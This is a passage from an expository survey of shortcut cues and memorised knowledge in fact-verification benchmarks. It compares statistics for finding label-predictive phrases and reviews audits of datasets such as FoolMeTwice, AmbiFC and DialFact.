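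The most common type by far was finding a passage that directly states or contradicts the claim. Combining information from several places was much rarer overall, although about half of the examples in one dataset, AggreFact-CNN, required it. Step-by-step checking of a claim occurred in at most about 0.9% of any dataset's examples. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that high scores mainly show that a system can find the relevant passage and recognize a match.

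Their small verifier, trained on the written reasoning, made errors consistent with this. Its most common mistake on LLMAggreFact was accepting a claim because it shared words with the document, which happened in 5.3% of all examples. MiniCheck, a larger specialized verifier, made the opposite mistake when it rejected "Water boils at 100C" because the document gave the temperature as 212F.

The study's method probably makes the benchmarks look somewhat easier than they are, because it discarded the examples where GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the label. These made up about a fifth of the data and likely included many of the hardest cases. Written reasoning may also differ from how a model reaches its answer. In the boiling-point example, the small verifier gave the right verdict after writing that 100C equals 100F. The study still identifies a weakness in benchmarks that require the evidence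 but very little reasoning about it, which claim-only tests can't detect.

### Answering from memory

A large language model may correctly classify a claim as true even when the wording contains no clue. For example, "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland" comes from a dataset that a program generated from a template. A false claim from the same template would differ only in its place names, so the grammar doesn't indicate whether a claim is true, but most language models have learned where Zürich is from their training data.

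McKenna, Li and colleagues showed in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) that such knowledge can override a premise. They tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B with four examples in the prompt and no training on the dataset, so the models had little chance to learn its cues. They replaced the original premises with random ones about the same people or things. For instance, "George Bush is a politician from Texas" followed from the original premise, that he was governor, but not from its replacement, that he resided in Texas.

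The models were about twice as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" when they separately judged the hypothesis true. On an ordinary test set, this would look much like the success of a hypothesis-only classifier. But *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the bias comes from pretraining, not from artifacts in the dataset. Rewriting the claims to balance their phrases would not remove it.

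Newer models can verify many claims this way. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, tested models on nine datasets without giving them any evidence. GPT-4.1 reached an average AUC of 84.0 (chance is 50). Three small open models averaged 72.0 with similar prompting. Adding five web search results per claim raised their average to 77.5, still below GPT-4.1's score without evidence.

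Comparing two kinds of claim-only model can help show whether a high score comes from stored facts or from cues in the claims' wording. A classifier trained on word frequencies has no stored facts but can learn a dataset's cues, while a language model that has not been trained on the dataset has stored facts but has had little opportunity to learn the cues. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* reports results for both as macro-F1, which averages performance over the labels so that always choosing the most common one earns a low score.

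| Claim-only model | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random guessing | 23.3 | 33.2 | 32.8 | 21.8 |
| word-frequency classifier, trained on the dataset | 37.1 | 39.6 | 59.5 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, not trained on it | 43.4 | 39.3 | 44.8 | 17.5 |

On ClimateCheck, a set of social-media posts about climate, the word-frequency classifier scored almost 15 points higher than Llama. Wording or topics must therefore predict many of the labels. On AVeriTeC, Llama did better, which suggests that knowledge matters more there. The comparison is imperfect because Llama's score also depends on which labels it tends to predict. On ClimateFEVER, it labelled more than 85% of the claims "refutes", so its low score does not mean that it had no knowledge of climate.

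Another way to isolate the effect of memory is to hide the names in a claim. "[Person] did not play for [team]" still contains the cue "did not", but a model can no longer recall facts about the player. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) did this with 2,554 claims. Hiding names also removes information that a model could use legitimately, so the study included a control, GPT-2-XL, whose training data predates 97.5% of the claims. With names hidden, the modern models became much worse at recognizing true claims, although their overall accuracy appeared unaffected. GPT-2-XL became better at recognizing true claims. The modern models must therefore have been recalling many of the outcomes.

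*Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) measures memory more directly, for fact-checks that involve images as well as text. It has a language model write a fact-checking article from the claim alone, then compares the evidence in that article with the evidence professional fact-checkers published. The more of the published evidence the model can produce, the less its benchmark score shows about how well it uses evidence it is given.

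### Reading the measures together

For a new dataset, a researcher can combine these measures as follows.

1. Compare claim-only accuracy with the majority baseline on the test split. The difference shows how much the claims give away to that classifier, through cues or memory. If it is small, shortcuts that involve both texts are still possible, so test for word overlap too.
2. Rank the phrases in the training split by LMI, separately for each label, to see which writing habits might be responsible.
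3. For each phrase near the top, compare p(l|w) in the test split with the base rate there. A phrase with a share close to the base rate ranks high mainly because it is common. One that hardly occurs in the test split can't explain the score.
4. Use coverage to calculate how much accuracy each remaining phrase adds to a constant guess. If the gains are far smaller than the difference from step 1, the classifier is combining weak cues, using patterns missing from the list, or drawing on knowledge.
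5. If the claim-only model is a pretrained one, hide the names or compare it with a word-frequency classifier to estimate the role of memory.
6. To find out whether a model with evidence relies on the claim alone, keep the claim and change the evidence so that a different label becomes correct. A model that keeps its old answer is not using the evidence for that claim, however low the LMI of its phrases.

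## Other statistics for finding cues, and what counts as spurious

Researchers looking for cues have ranked phrases by several statistics besides LMI, and a phrase near the top of one list can be near the bottom of another. The invented dataset of 10,000 claims is useful for comparing them. REFUTES claims make up 20% of the dataset and contain 166 of the 200 occurrences of "did not", 880 of the 4,000 occurrences of "is a", and all three occurrences of the rare name pair.

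### Smoothed PMI

Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to the raw counts (add-100 smoothing) to keep rare words from the top of their PMI rankings. Smoothing pulls rare words towards the base rate and affects common words much less. Suppose a word occurs three times in SNLI, always in contradictions. With 100 extra occurrences for each of the three labels, 103 of its 303 occurrences are in contradictions, which is 34%, barely above the base rate. For a word that occurs 1,000 times, always in contradictions, the share after smoothing is still 85%.

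This works for SNLI because its labels are about equally common. In the invented dataset, adding 100 occurrences for each label would pull every phrase towards an even split, so the 200 extra occurrences should follow the base rates, with 40 for REFUTES and 160 for SUPPORTS. The REFUTES share is then 51.5% for "did not", 21.9% for "is a" and 21.2% for the name pair, which gives smoothed PMI scores of 0.95, 0.09 and 0.06. The order is the same as with LMI, but "is a" now scores about a tenth as much as "did not".

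The number 100 is arbitrary, and its effect depends on the size of the dataset. In SNLI's half a million training pairs it mostly affects rare words, but in a dataset of a few thousand claims it would flatten nearly all the differences between phrases.

### The z-statistic

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, object that rankings by PMI need arbitrary cutoffs to exclude rare words. They propose a standard significance test instead:

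z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here p̂ is the observed share of a phrase's occurrences that carry the label, n is the number of occurrences, and p₀ is the share expected if the phrase is unrelated to the label. Gardner and colleagues set p₀ to one divided by the number of labels. If the labels are unbalanced, this would flag almost every common phrase as a cue for the majority label. *CKBP v2* (Fang, Do and colleagues, 2023) uses the base rate instead. With p₀ = 0.2, z is 22.3 for "did not", 3.2 for "is a" and 3.5 for the name pair.

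A researcher who tests thousands of phrases will get some high values by chance. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. Gardner and colleagues used a level of 0.01 and tested 28,000 words, so they required a result that chance would produce less than once in 2.8 million tests, which corresponds to a z of about 5. If the invented dataset had 28,000 different bigrams, only "did not" would pass. "Is a" would pass a single test at the 0.01 level, but about 22 of 28,000 unrelated bigrams would score as high by chance.

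The value for the name pair is misleading in any case, because the test assumes that p̂ roughly follows a normal distribution, which is wrong for three occurrences. Under that assumption, the probability of the pair's perfect record arising by chance is about 0.03%, but the true figure is 0.8%. The correction doesn't fix this. A bigram that occurred seven times, always in REFUTES claims, would pass with a z of 5.3, but an exact calculation would require ten such occurrences. Fang and colleagues avoid most of the problem by ignoring words that occur fewer than 20 times.

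In SNLI, Gardner and colleagues found many more words associated with labels than a PMI ranking would suggest. "For" and "to" had the highest z for neutral, and "there" had the highest for entailment. Such words are very common, and the label's share of the examples containing them differs only slightly from a third, so PMI ranks them low. They may still reflect annotators' habits, such as adding a purpose to make a hypothesis neutral.

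Gardner and colleagues tested whether a model had learned these associations by giving it single words, with the other sentence left empty. The model was ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher in the high-z group, by 14.7 points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how a model treats the words in context. The high-z groups probably also included strong cues such as "nobody", so the result does not isolate the effect of weak ones.

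For a fixed share, z grows with the square root of n. In a dataset ten times as large with the same proportions, "is a" would have a z of 10 and pass, although it would be no more useful for guessing labels. The number of words that pass therefore depends on a dataset's size as well as its bias. Fang and colleagues flagged 83 of 3,852 words in a set of about 5,000 commonsense statements and concluded that it contained relatively few artifacts. But a word that occurred 20 times there would have passed as a cue for "plausible" only if at least about 64% of its occurrences were in plausible statements, against a base rate of 22%, so weaker cues could easily have been missed.

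The test is more useful while a dataset is being built. For *JAMP*, Sugimoto, Onoe and Yanaka (2023) generated Japanese inference problems about time from templates and ran the test during construction. When a word correlated with a label, they changed the vocabulary or the templates. In the finished training set, only one word, a common past-tense verb form, clearly correlated with a label.

### Productivity and coverage

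*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) examines how much a model could gain by following a cue. In the dataset it studies, each item has a claim, a reason for it and two candidate warrants, which are unstated assumptions that could link the reason to the claim. The model has to choose the correct warrant. A cue is applicable to an item if it occurs in one warrant but not the other. Its coverage is the share of items to which it is applicable, and its productivity is the share of those items in which the warrant that contains it is correct.

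The word "not" had a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%. Someone who chose the warrant with "not" whenever possible and guessed at random in the remaining cases would therefore be right about 57% of the time. A cue is useful if its productivity exceeds 1/m, where m is the number of labels.

Schulte and colleagues adapted these measures to FEVER, where each item has only one claim. They defined coverage as the share of claims that contain the cue, and productivity as the share of those claims that carry the cue's most common label. This definition only makes sense if the labels are balanced, so they randomly discarded claims from the larger classes until the classes were equal in size. They averaged the results over ten such samples.

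The invented dataset shows why balancing is necessary. Without it, "is a" has a productivity of 0.78 for SUPPORTS, which looks high but is slightly below the base rate of 80%. Keeping all 2,000 REFUTES claims and a random 2,000 SUPPORTS claims gives these values on average:

| Bigram | Productivity | Coverage | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 0.95 | 0.044 | 0.083 |
| is a | 0.53 | 0.415 | 0.466 |
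| rare name pair | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The last column gives the harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the smaller of two numbers. Ullrich and colleagues used it to combine productivity and coverage for their Czech data. With two labels, productivity can't fall below one half, but coverage can fall almost to zero, so coverage largely decides the ranking. This is why "is a" ranks far ahead of "did not". In the Czech data, "je" ("is") came first and "není" ("is not") only 21st.

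Schulte and colleagues reduced this problem by subtracting 1/m from productivity, which gives a value they call utility, and then taking the harmonic mean of utility and coverage. In the invented dataset, this ranks "did not" first, with a score of 0.080 against 0.056 for "is a". In FEVER, however, it still ranks "to", "an", "and" and "is" above "not" and "only".

Multiplying utility by coverage would have been easier to interpret, because the product is the accuracy a cue adds to random guessing. Based on Schulte and colleagues' rounded figures, "only" and "not" each add about 2 points in FEVER, "to" and "is" about 1.3, and "an" and "and" less than 1. In the warrant dataset, "not" adds 7 points, so it was a much bigger problem there than in FEVER. Schulte and colleagues concluded that FEVER is fairly free of superficial patterns, but noted that this conflicts with Schuster and colleagues'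 claim-only results. Those results can reflect many cues combined.

They also proposed dataset-weighted cue information (DCI), which is the square root of the product of two factors. The first is 1 minus the entropy of the labels among claims with the cue, after adjusting for class size. The second is the cube root of the cue's coverage. DCI is 0.44 for "did not", 0.26 for the name pair and 0.04 for "is a". The cube root reduces the effect of frequency so much that the name pair scores well above "is a" with only three occurrences. Schulte and colleagues applied DCI to skip-grams, which allow gaps between words, so a pattern such as "There … a" counts as the same cue whatever comes in between. Their top single word for separating SUPPORTS from REFUTES was "only".

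### Measuring association without frequency

Linguists have had a similar debate about measures of association between words. Gries (2022), in *What do (some of) our association measures measure (most)?*, argues that several popular measures mostly reflect frequency. He collected the nouns that follow "fast", "quick", "rapid" and "swift" in the British National Corpus. Frequency alone explained 93% to 98% of the variation in the log-likelihood ratio G², while the strength of association explained 3% to 6%. The t-score behaved similarly, but PMI hardly depended on frequency.

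One of his examples compares campaign speeches by Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. "Hillaryclinton", from her web address, occurs 26 times, always in her speeches. "About" occurs 1,965 times, 579 of them in her speeches. The two words have almost the same G² values, 81.6 and 81.7, although "hillaryclinton" identifies the speaker almost perfectly and "about" is nearly useless for that purpose.

Gries recommends the log odds ratio, which compares the odds of a label among a phrase's occurrences with the odds among all other phrases:

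log odds ratio = ln( (a · d) / (b · c) )

For "did not" and REFUTES, a and b are the number of times the bigram occurs in REFUTES and SUPPORTS claims, and c and d are the same counts for all other bigrams. Gries adds 0.5 to each count to avoid dividing by zero. The result is 2.97 for "did not", 0.13 for "is a" and 3.33 for the name pair.

The name pair ranks first because the log odds ratio does not reflect how little evidence there is for it. Gries addresses this by reporting frequency separately, for instance by plotting each phrase's association against its frequency. A reader can then see that a strong association is based on three occurrences.

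Gries did not test LMI, but his criticism applies to it because LMI also mixes frequency with association. He accepts, however, that mixed measures can be adequate for practical purposes.

He also notes that the observations behind all these tables are not independent. In FEVER, an annotator could write several claims from one Wikipedia sentence, so ten occurrences of a name may come from a single source. A significance test that counts them as ten independent observations will overstate their significance.

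The table shows the three bigrams under each measure and what each measure is best suited for. The values for productivity and accuracy gain come from the balanced version of the dataset.

| Measure | did not | is a | rare name pair | Best for finding out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMI (millionths) | 2,362 | 839 | 48 | which phrases account for most of the association with a label |
| Smoothed PMI | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.06 | which fairly common phrases are strong cues |
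| z-statistic | 22.3 | 3.2 | 3.5 | whether an association could be an accident |
| Productivity | 0.95 | 0.53 | 1.00 | how often a guess based on the phrase would be right |
| Utility × coverage (points) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.04 | how much accuracy the phrase adds to random guessing |
| Log odds ratio | 2.97 | 0.13 | 3.33 | how strong an association is, whatever its frequency |

### Whether any word should predict the label

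Researchers cannot determine from any of these statistics whether a system would be wrong to use a cue. Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position, that all correlations between single words and labels are spurious in any task that requires understanding language. They call such tasks competency problems and define them as tasks where, for every word w, p(l|w) is the same for every label l.

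Gardner and colleagues argue that context can reverse the effect of any word. "Amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, but a reviewer can negate it or use it sarcastically, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. They accept that the correlation is useful if the only goal is to sort reviews accurately, but it becomes a problem when the goal is to test whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment.

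They model annotators' bias as a process of rejection. Suppose there are two equally common labels, and a word is equally common with both. An annotator thinks of a sentence, and if it combines the word with the unwanted label, discards it with probability r and starts again. Of the sentences with the word, half have the wanted label, and all of these survive. Of the other half, a share of 1 − r survives. The word's share of the wanted label in the finished data is therefore

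p(l|w) = ½ / ( ½ + ½(1 − r) ) = 1 / (2 − r)

This is 0.5 if annotators reject nothing, 0.67 if they reject half of the unwanted sentences, and 1 if they reject all of them. Gardner and colleagues claim only that real annotation has a similar outcome, not that annotators work this way.

When the labels are not equally common, the same process multiplies the odds of the wanted label by 1/(1 − r). In the invented dataset, the odds of REFUTES are 1 to 4 overall and 166 to 34 for claims with "did not", almost 20 times as high. Annotators would have had to reject 95% of the SUPPORTS claims with "did not" to produce this difference. The log odds ratio is a natural measure of such a bias because it depends only on r, not on how common the phrase is.

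Collecting more data in the same way does not reduce the bias. If annotators reject 5% of the unwanted sentences containing a word, the share of that word's occurrences with the more common label settles at 51.3% instead of 50%. The word would need about 37,000 occurrences before a test of 28,000 words could detect this difference, so tests will find more artifacts in larger datasets even if the annotators are no more biased. Recruiting more annotators helps only to the extent that their biases differ, and shared instructions tend to make those biases similar.

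Gardner and colleagues allow for exceptions. In one of their datasets, the task is to decide whether a phrase such as "with forks" belongs to the verb or the noun before it. After "have" and a noun, a phrase beginning with "of" nearly always belongs to the noun, and they do not count this as an artifact. The words "have" and "of" predict the label here because of a rule of English, so an association alone can't be enough to make a cue spurious.

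### Correlation and causation

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, distinguishes two properties that people tend to conflate when they call a feature "spurious". A feature is informative if it predicts the label. The label is invariant to a feature if changing that feature alone would not change the label. He illustrates the difference with invented restaurant reviews such as "the pizza was delicious", each with a subject, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective.

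If reviewers like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts a positive label. Replacing it with "sushi" would not change a review's sentiment, so "pizza" is informative even though the label is invariant to it. Eisenstein considers this kind of correlation worth removing because it is likely to disappear among reviewers with different tastes.

Suppose 10% of positive reviews use a negation ("wasn't disappointing"), and so do 10% of negative ones ("wasn't delicious"). Negation then doesn't predict the label, but adjectives do, since positive adjectives appear in 90% of positive reviews and only 10% of negative ones. Adjectives would stop being informative only if half of all reviews used a negation. Few people write that way, and the lack of such balance is not a bias in any ordinary sense. Even with perfect balance, replacing "delicious" with "greasy" would still flip the label. Eisenstein concludes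 that nearly every word will correlate with labels in realistic data, and that researchers need knowledge of the task to decide which correlations matter.

Negation is the best-known artifact, but under Eisenstein's distinction it is a less pure example of a spurious cue than the word "movie" would be if "movie" predicted SUPPORTS. Removing the negation from "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" changes the correct label from REFUTES to SUPPORTS, so the label is not invariant to "did not". Changing "starred in a movie" to "starred in a film" should never change the label. Eisenstein acknowledges that negation is no worse than an adjective by either property, and that treating it as a special problem needs some further reason.

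*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) develops this point by defining two types of spurious feature, and argues that the more common type in language tasks can affect the label. A model trained to ignore such a feature would make mistakes, because a word like "not" can change whether a claim is true. The model must take the word into account without treating it as sufficient to determine the label.

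Negation is also a worrying cue because its link with a label may not hold outside the dataset. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, states that negation goes with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text written under more natural conditions. It cites Gururangan and colleagues and Poliak and colleagues, who studied NLI datasets rather than ordinary text, so the claim about natural text has weaker support than the claim about crowdsourced data. Still, whether a link holds outside the dataset is a suitable criterion for claim verification, where the share of negated claims that are false depends on who writes them.

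### How much balance is desirable

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, question the aim of removing all correlations from training data. They first argue that balancing single words is not enough, using a training set of four phrases:

| Phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

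Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' condition. A model can still memorize the four bigrams, and it will then label "not very good" positive because the phrase contains "very good". If curators balanced the bigrams too, the same problem would arise with longer phrases. If they balanced every combination of words up to the length of the longest text, nothing would be left to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that any intermediate level of balancing would remove all the spurious correlations and still leave enough useful information.

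Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that perfectly balanced data would be undesirable, because a model trained on it could not learn the default assumptions people rely on when context is missing, for example that someone who receives a gift is happy. They would rather keep the correlations, use more examples of negation and sarcasm to teach models when to override them, and let models decline to answer when unsure. To show the danger of forcing an answer, they gave a sentiment model the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." The model was 99.99% confident that this was positive, though the sentence doesn't say whether the surprise was pleasant. They would not want models to use social stereotypes as defaults, and they accept that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalization.

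The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Gardner and colleagues care most about testing understanding and say only that training data should "presumably" meet the same condition. Schwartz and Stanovsky focus mainly on training data. A researcher could train a model on natural, unbalanced text and test it on balanced data.

The case for default assumptions is also weaker in claim verification than in most language tasks. The label NOT ENOUGH INFO lets a system decline to answer when the evidence is insufficient, and a system that instead relies on what is usually true will get those claims wrong.

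Balance is also easier to achieve because the label depends on a second text. A curator can pair each claim with evidence that supports it and with different evidence that refutes it. Every word and combination of words in the claims then occurs equally often with both labels, and half the claims need not be negative. This answers Schwartz and Stanovsky's objection about longer phrases, at least for the claims, and preserves what a system should learn, which is the relation between claim and evidence.

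## What audits of later datasets found

FEVER's annotators worked under time pressure and followed one set of instructions. Later datasets took their claims from other sources, including a game, search engine questions, conversations, science news, fact-checking websites and language models. Their creators generally knew about FEVER's cues and tried to avoid them, and several checked their datasets with LMI or a claim-only classifier.

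Claim-only scores for three of these datasets are fairly easy to compare, because each comes from a BERT classifier trained on that dataset's own claims. The last column gives the classifier's gain over the majority baseline as a share of the gain a perfect score would give.

| Dataset | Origin of the claims | Labels | Majority baseline | Claim only | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Wikipedia facts that annotators altered | 2 | 50.0 | 79.1 | 58% |
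| FoolMeTwice | a game between players | 2 | 51.0 | 61.9 | 22% |
| AmbiFC | questions typed into a search engine | 2 | 68.6 | 71.7 | 10% |
| AmbiFC | the same | 3 | 60.5 | 62.2 | 4% |

### Claims written to fool other people

Eisenschlos and colleagues believed that FEVER's problem had a more basic cause than crowd workers' habits, because nobody had defined what makes a good claim. They built FoolMeTwice, a game that gave its players, who were Google employees, a reason to write convincing claims. In the first phase, a player gets a random Wikipedia page, writes a true or false claim, and highlights one or two passages that support or refute it. The interface shows which passages a simple search program would retrieve for the claim, so the player can reword the claim to share fewer words with its evidence.

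In the second phase, another player sees two claims and has to pick the false one before time runs out. A correct answer earns up to 120 points, with fewer points as time passes, and each hint from Wikipedia uses up 30 seconds. The claim's author gets the points that the other player did not earn, but only if that player answers correctly in the end. An author therefore earns nothing for a claim that is impossible to judge or one that people can reject at a glance, such as FEVER's "Toy Story is incapable of being a film".

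Players found ways to write false claims without negating anything. One player wrote that animal hunts in the Colosseum "continued until the 10th century", but according to the page, they continued until at least 523. Another wrote that critics attacked the novel *Sister Carrie* for taking "the Lord's title in vain", when they had complained that it never mentioned God's name. Players picked the wrong claim about 20% of the time. Eisenschlos and colleagues searched for claims that players consistently solved without hints and found none.

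BERT scored 61.9% on FoolMeTwice from the claims alone and 78.1% with the correct evidence. On FEVER, with the NOT ENOUGH INFO claims left out, it scored 79.1% without evidence and 93.3% with it. The gains from evidence were similar, at 16 points on FoolMeTwice and 14 on FEVER. Fewer cues in the claims can't be the only reason FoolMeTwice is harder, because on the claims that the claim-only classifier got wrong, the model with evidence still scored lower on FoolMeTwice (66.4%) than on FEVER (79.3%).

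The comparison also slightly favors FoolMeTwice because its training set is smaller. It has 10,419 claims, while FEVER has about 110,000 with the same two labels. A classifier trained on a tenth of the examples has less opportunity to learn weak cues. Training the FEVER classifier on a random 10,000 claims would have shown how much of the 17-point difference comes from training set size.

The LMI rankings are consistent with the classifier results. The top bigrams for REFUTES in FoolMeTwice's training set are "the second", "is a", "was a" and "was the". None of the top ten reappears in the top ten for the development set, whereas seven bigrams appear in both of the lists that Eisenschlos and colleagues made for FEVER. They report seeing no annotator strategies in the FoolMeTwice lists. This is slightly too generous, since "has never" ranks seventh in the training list, though its score is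 less than a quarter of the score for "did not" in FEVER by the same method.

### How a subject becomes tied to a label

The development list for FoolMeTwice contains "innocent iii" and "pope innocent". These are topical bigrams, which name a subject, here a medieval pope. No annotator habitually writes false sentences about Innocent III, so the bigrams must be on the list for another reason.

The score allows a good guess at what happened. The development set has 1,169 claims, 49% of them refuted. If ten claims mention Innocent III and nine of those are refuted, then

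LMI = (9 / 1,169) × ln(0.90 / 0.49) = 0.0047

which matches the published value of 0.00467. This assumes that the researchers divided by the number of claims. If they had divided by the number of bigrams, the score would require more than a hundred mentions of the pope, which is implausible for a set drawn from 209 Wikipedia pages.

Nine refuted claims out of ten could easily be luck. If labels were random, about 1% of subjects with ten claims would have nine refuted, and smaller groups would be lopsided far more often. For example, if each of the 209 pages had five claims, each equally likely to be true or false, all five claims would have the same label on about 13 pages.

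Such associations may also have causes other than chance. Claims from one page are not independent, because one person may write several of them, and a player who finds a good way to make a false claim about a subject may reuse it. The page's content can also affect which labels its claims receive. In FEVER, "wyatt earp" was associated with NOT ENOUGH INFO, perhaps because annotators wrote about details missing from the introduction of his page.

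Names rank high mainly in small datasets. Ten claims make up almost 0.9% of FoolMeTwice's development set but would be only 0.05% of FEVER's, which has about 20,000 claims. Repetition within a title can raise a name's rank further. The FoolMeTwice list also includes "mad ," and ", mad", presumably from the film *It's a Mad, Mad, Mad, Mad World*, whose title contains each three times.

How the data is split determines whether such a tie can help a classifier. With a random split, some claims about Innocent III would be in the training set and others in the test set, and a claim-only classifier could gain by memorizing that claims about him tend to be false. Eisenschlos and colleagues prevented this by keeping all claims from one page in the same part of the data, as in FEVER. Comparing a claim-only classifier's accuracy under both kinds of split would estimate how much of that accuracy depends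 on subjects.

Splitting by page can still leave related claims in both the training and test sets, because different pages can share a subject. The pages for two colors, for example, might both mention visible light. For claims about current events, a stricter test is to train on older claims and test on newer ones. If a politician's name is correlated with the label "false" because of one rumor, the correlation should disappear once people stop repeating the rumor. A correlation that comes from a writing habit, such as the use of "did not", should remain under both kinds of split as long as the same people write the claims under the same instructions.

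A researcher can test for writing habits by having different groups of workers write the training and test claims. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues tried this for AmbiFC, but the source questions turned out to overlap between the two sets. They therefore divided the data again by Wikipedia page, which mixed the two groups of writers.

### Claims rewritten from search questions

Thorne, Glockner and colleagues built the dataset later named AmbiFC from BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions that people had asked a search engine. Workers turned each question into a statement, keeping as many of its words as possible. For example, "Is sweet Italian sausage the same as mild?" became "Sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild." The workers did not aim for a true or a false statement, and they had almost no freedom in how to phrase it. Two people rewrote each question, and their versions differed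 in only 28 cases, all because of how they had handled a negation.

The researchers then ranked all bigrams with more than 50 occurrences by LMI. Four very common ones, "the same", "is the", "is a" and "there is", occur in about a quarter of the data, and they got high scores because of their frequency. To separate frequent phrases from strong cues, Thorne, Glockner and colleagues also computed the label entropy of each bigram:

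H(w) = − Σ_l p(l|w) · log₂ p(l|w)

Entropy is zero if a bigram always occurs with the same label. It is highest when the bigram occurs equally often with each label, at 1 bit for two labels and 1.58 bits for three. The common bigrams had more than 1.5 bits with three labels, so none of them comes close to determining the label.

"There is" occurs in about 10% of the data and was more common in supported claims. Among the supported and refuted claims that contain it, the label entropy was 0.86 bits, which corresponds to a split of about 72 to 28. But roughly 68% of all supported and refuted claims in the dataset are supported, which gives an entropy of about 0.90 bits. A claim containing "there is" is therefore only three or four percentage points more likely than average to be supported.

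Entropy can mislead when labels are unbalanced, because it doesn't account for the base rates. In AmbiFC's training set, 62% of the pairs of a claim and a Wikipedia section are neutral, 26% supporting and 12% refuting, which gives an entropy of 1.30 bits. If the bigrams' entropies are based on the same pairs, a bigram with 1.5 bits has a more even mix of labels than the data as a whole. It must then be less common than expected in neutral pairs, which makes it a weak cue against that label. The Kullback–Leibler divergence avoids this problem because it measures the distance from the base rates instead of from an even split.

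Some rarer bigrams, such as "is possible", "can get" and "has never", did have low entropy. They were already unevenly distributed across labels in the original questions, so the rewriting didn't cause the association. Together they account for less than 2% of the dataset.

The claim-only BERT correctly classified 71.7% of the supported and refuted cases, 3.1 points above the baseline. The gain is small partly because of the labels rather than the wording of the claims. Because 69% of the cases are supported, a phrase changes the best guess only if it more than doubles the odds of refutation. Many AmbiFC claims also have both supporting and refuting sections, and a classifier given only the claim must misclassify one or the other.

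### Replies in a conversation

*DialFact* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2021) contains 22,245 claims, each of which is the last reply in a conversation. The conversations come from Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset in which one of the two speakers can look up articles. Programs produced about half of the claims by negating existing replies, swapping names or adjectives, or having a language model write something new from the wrong evidence. Crowd workers wrote the other half to fit a given label, with instructions to avoid words such as "do not" and "no" in refuted claims.

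The table lists the six bigrams with the highest LMI for REFUTED in the test set and the share of each bigram's occurrences that are in refuted claims. The base rates are calculated from the label counts.

| Claims | Base rate of REFUTED | Top bigrams and their shares |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.33 | he was (0.45), was born (0.64), spectrum visible (0.80), visible light (0.76), on spectrum (0.73), an american (0.50) |
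| generated | 0.19 | he was (0.40), singer songwriter (0.61), spectrum visible (0.82), visible light (0.74), on spectrum (0.78), an american (0.47) |
| written | 0.49 | only one (0.95), referred as (0.83), drama school (0.89), harry potter (0.60), pins are (0.83), only be (0.89) |

Gupta and colleagues saw no obvious lexical bias in the dataset. They point out that the list for all claims contains no plain negations, that its bigrams mostly concern particular topics and have low shares, and that the lists for different labels overlap considerably.

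The shares look less reassuring next to the base rates. In the generated claims, the 40% for "he was" is about twice the base rate of 19%, and the 78% for "on spectrum" is about four times as high. In the written claims, the 60% for "harry potter" is only 11 points above the base rate for those claims.

The overlap between the lists is not strong evidence either. A bigram's shares across the three labels add up to 1, so it cannot be more common than expected in all three. If "he was" is over-represented in both refuted and supported claims, it must be under-represented in NOT ENOUGH INFO. This would make sense for DialFact, where that label also covers replies that state no facts, such as "I haven't been but want to!" A bigram on both the refuted and supported lists doesn't distinguish supported claims from refuted ones very well, but it can help a classifier rule out NOT ENOUGH INFO.

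Three of the top six bigrams for the whole test set seem to come from one phrase, "on the spectrum of visible light", after stop words were removed. They probably reflect a group of conversations about colors. A program can easily make such a claim false by replacing one color with another, which leaves the rest of the phrase in place. This would tie the subject to the label without any human habit. The test set has about three claims for each conversation, so a few conversations on one subject can supply a cluster of similar claims.

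In the written claims, 95% of the occurrences of "only one" and 89% of those of "only be" are in refuted claims. FEVER's interface discouraged "not", and its annotators often used "only" instead. DialFact's workers were explicitly told to avoid negation, and some of them evidently used "only" for the same reason. Gupta and colleagues also report higher REFUTED shares for "did not" and "does not" in the written claims than in the generated ones, though both phrases have low LMI scores.

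A claim-only model scored 33.2% on DialFact, which is chance for three equally common labels. But the model was trained on synthetic claims that the researchers made from other conversations. They deliberately gave DialFact no training set, to prevent models from learning to solve the dataset instead of the task. The result shows that the cues in the synthetic claims don't help predict DialFact's labels, but it doesn't show how well a model could do by learning DialFact's own cues. Training a classifier on the 10,436 validation claims would test that.

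One example in the paper shows how models can err when a cue no longer predicts the label. In a reply, a speaker mentions the band Them Crooked Vultures, which Dave Grohl belonged to, and adds that it "was not one of his best groups". Human annotators labeled the reply as supported, since the evidence confirms that he was in the band. Four of six models labeled it as refuted, and Gupta and colleagues attribute the error to the words "not one of". Three of those four were trained on FEVER claims that other researchers had rewritten in a conversational style.

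### Scientific claims and the word "not"

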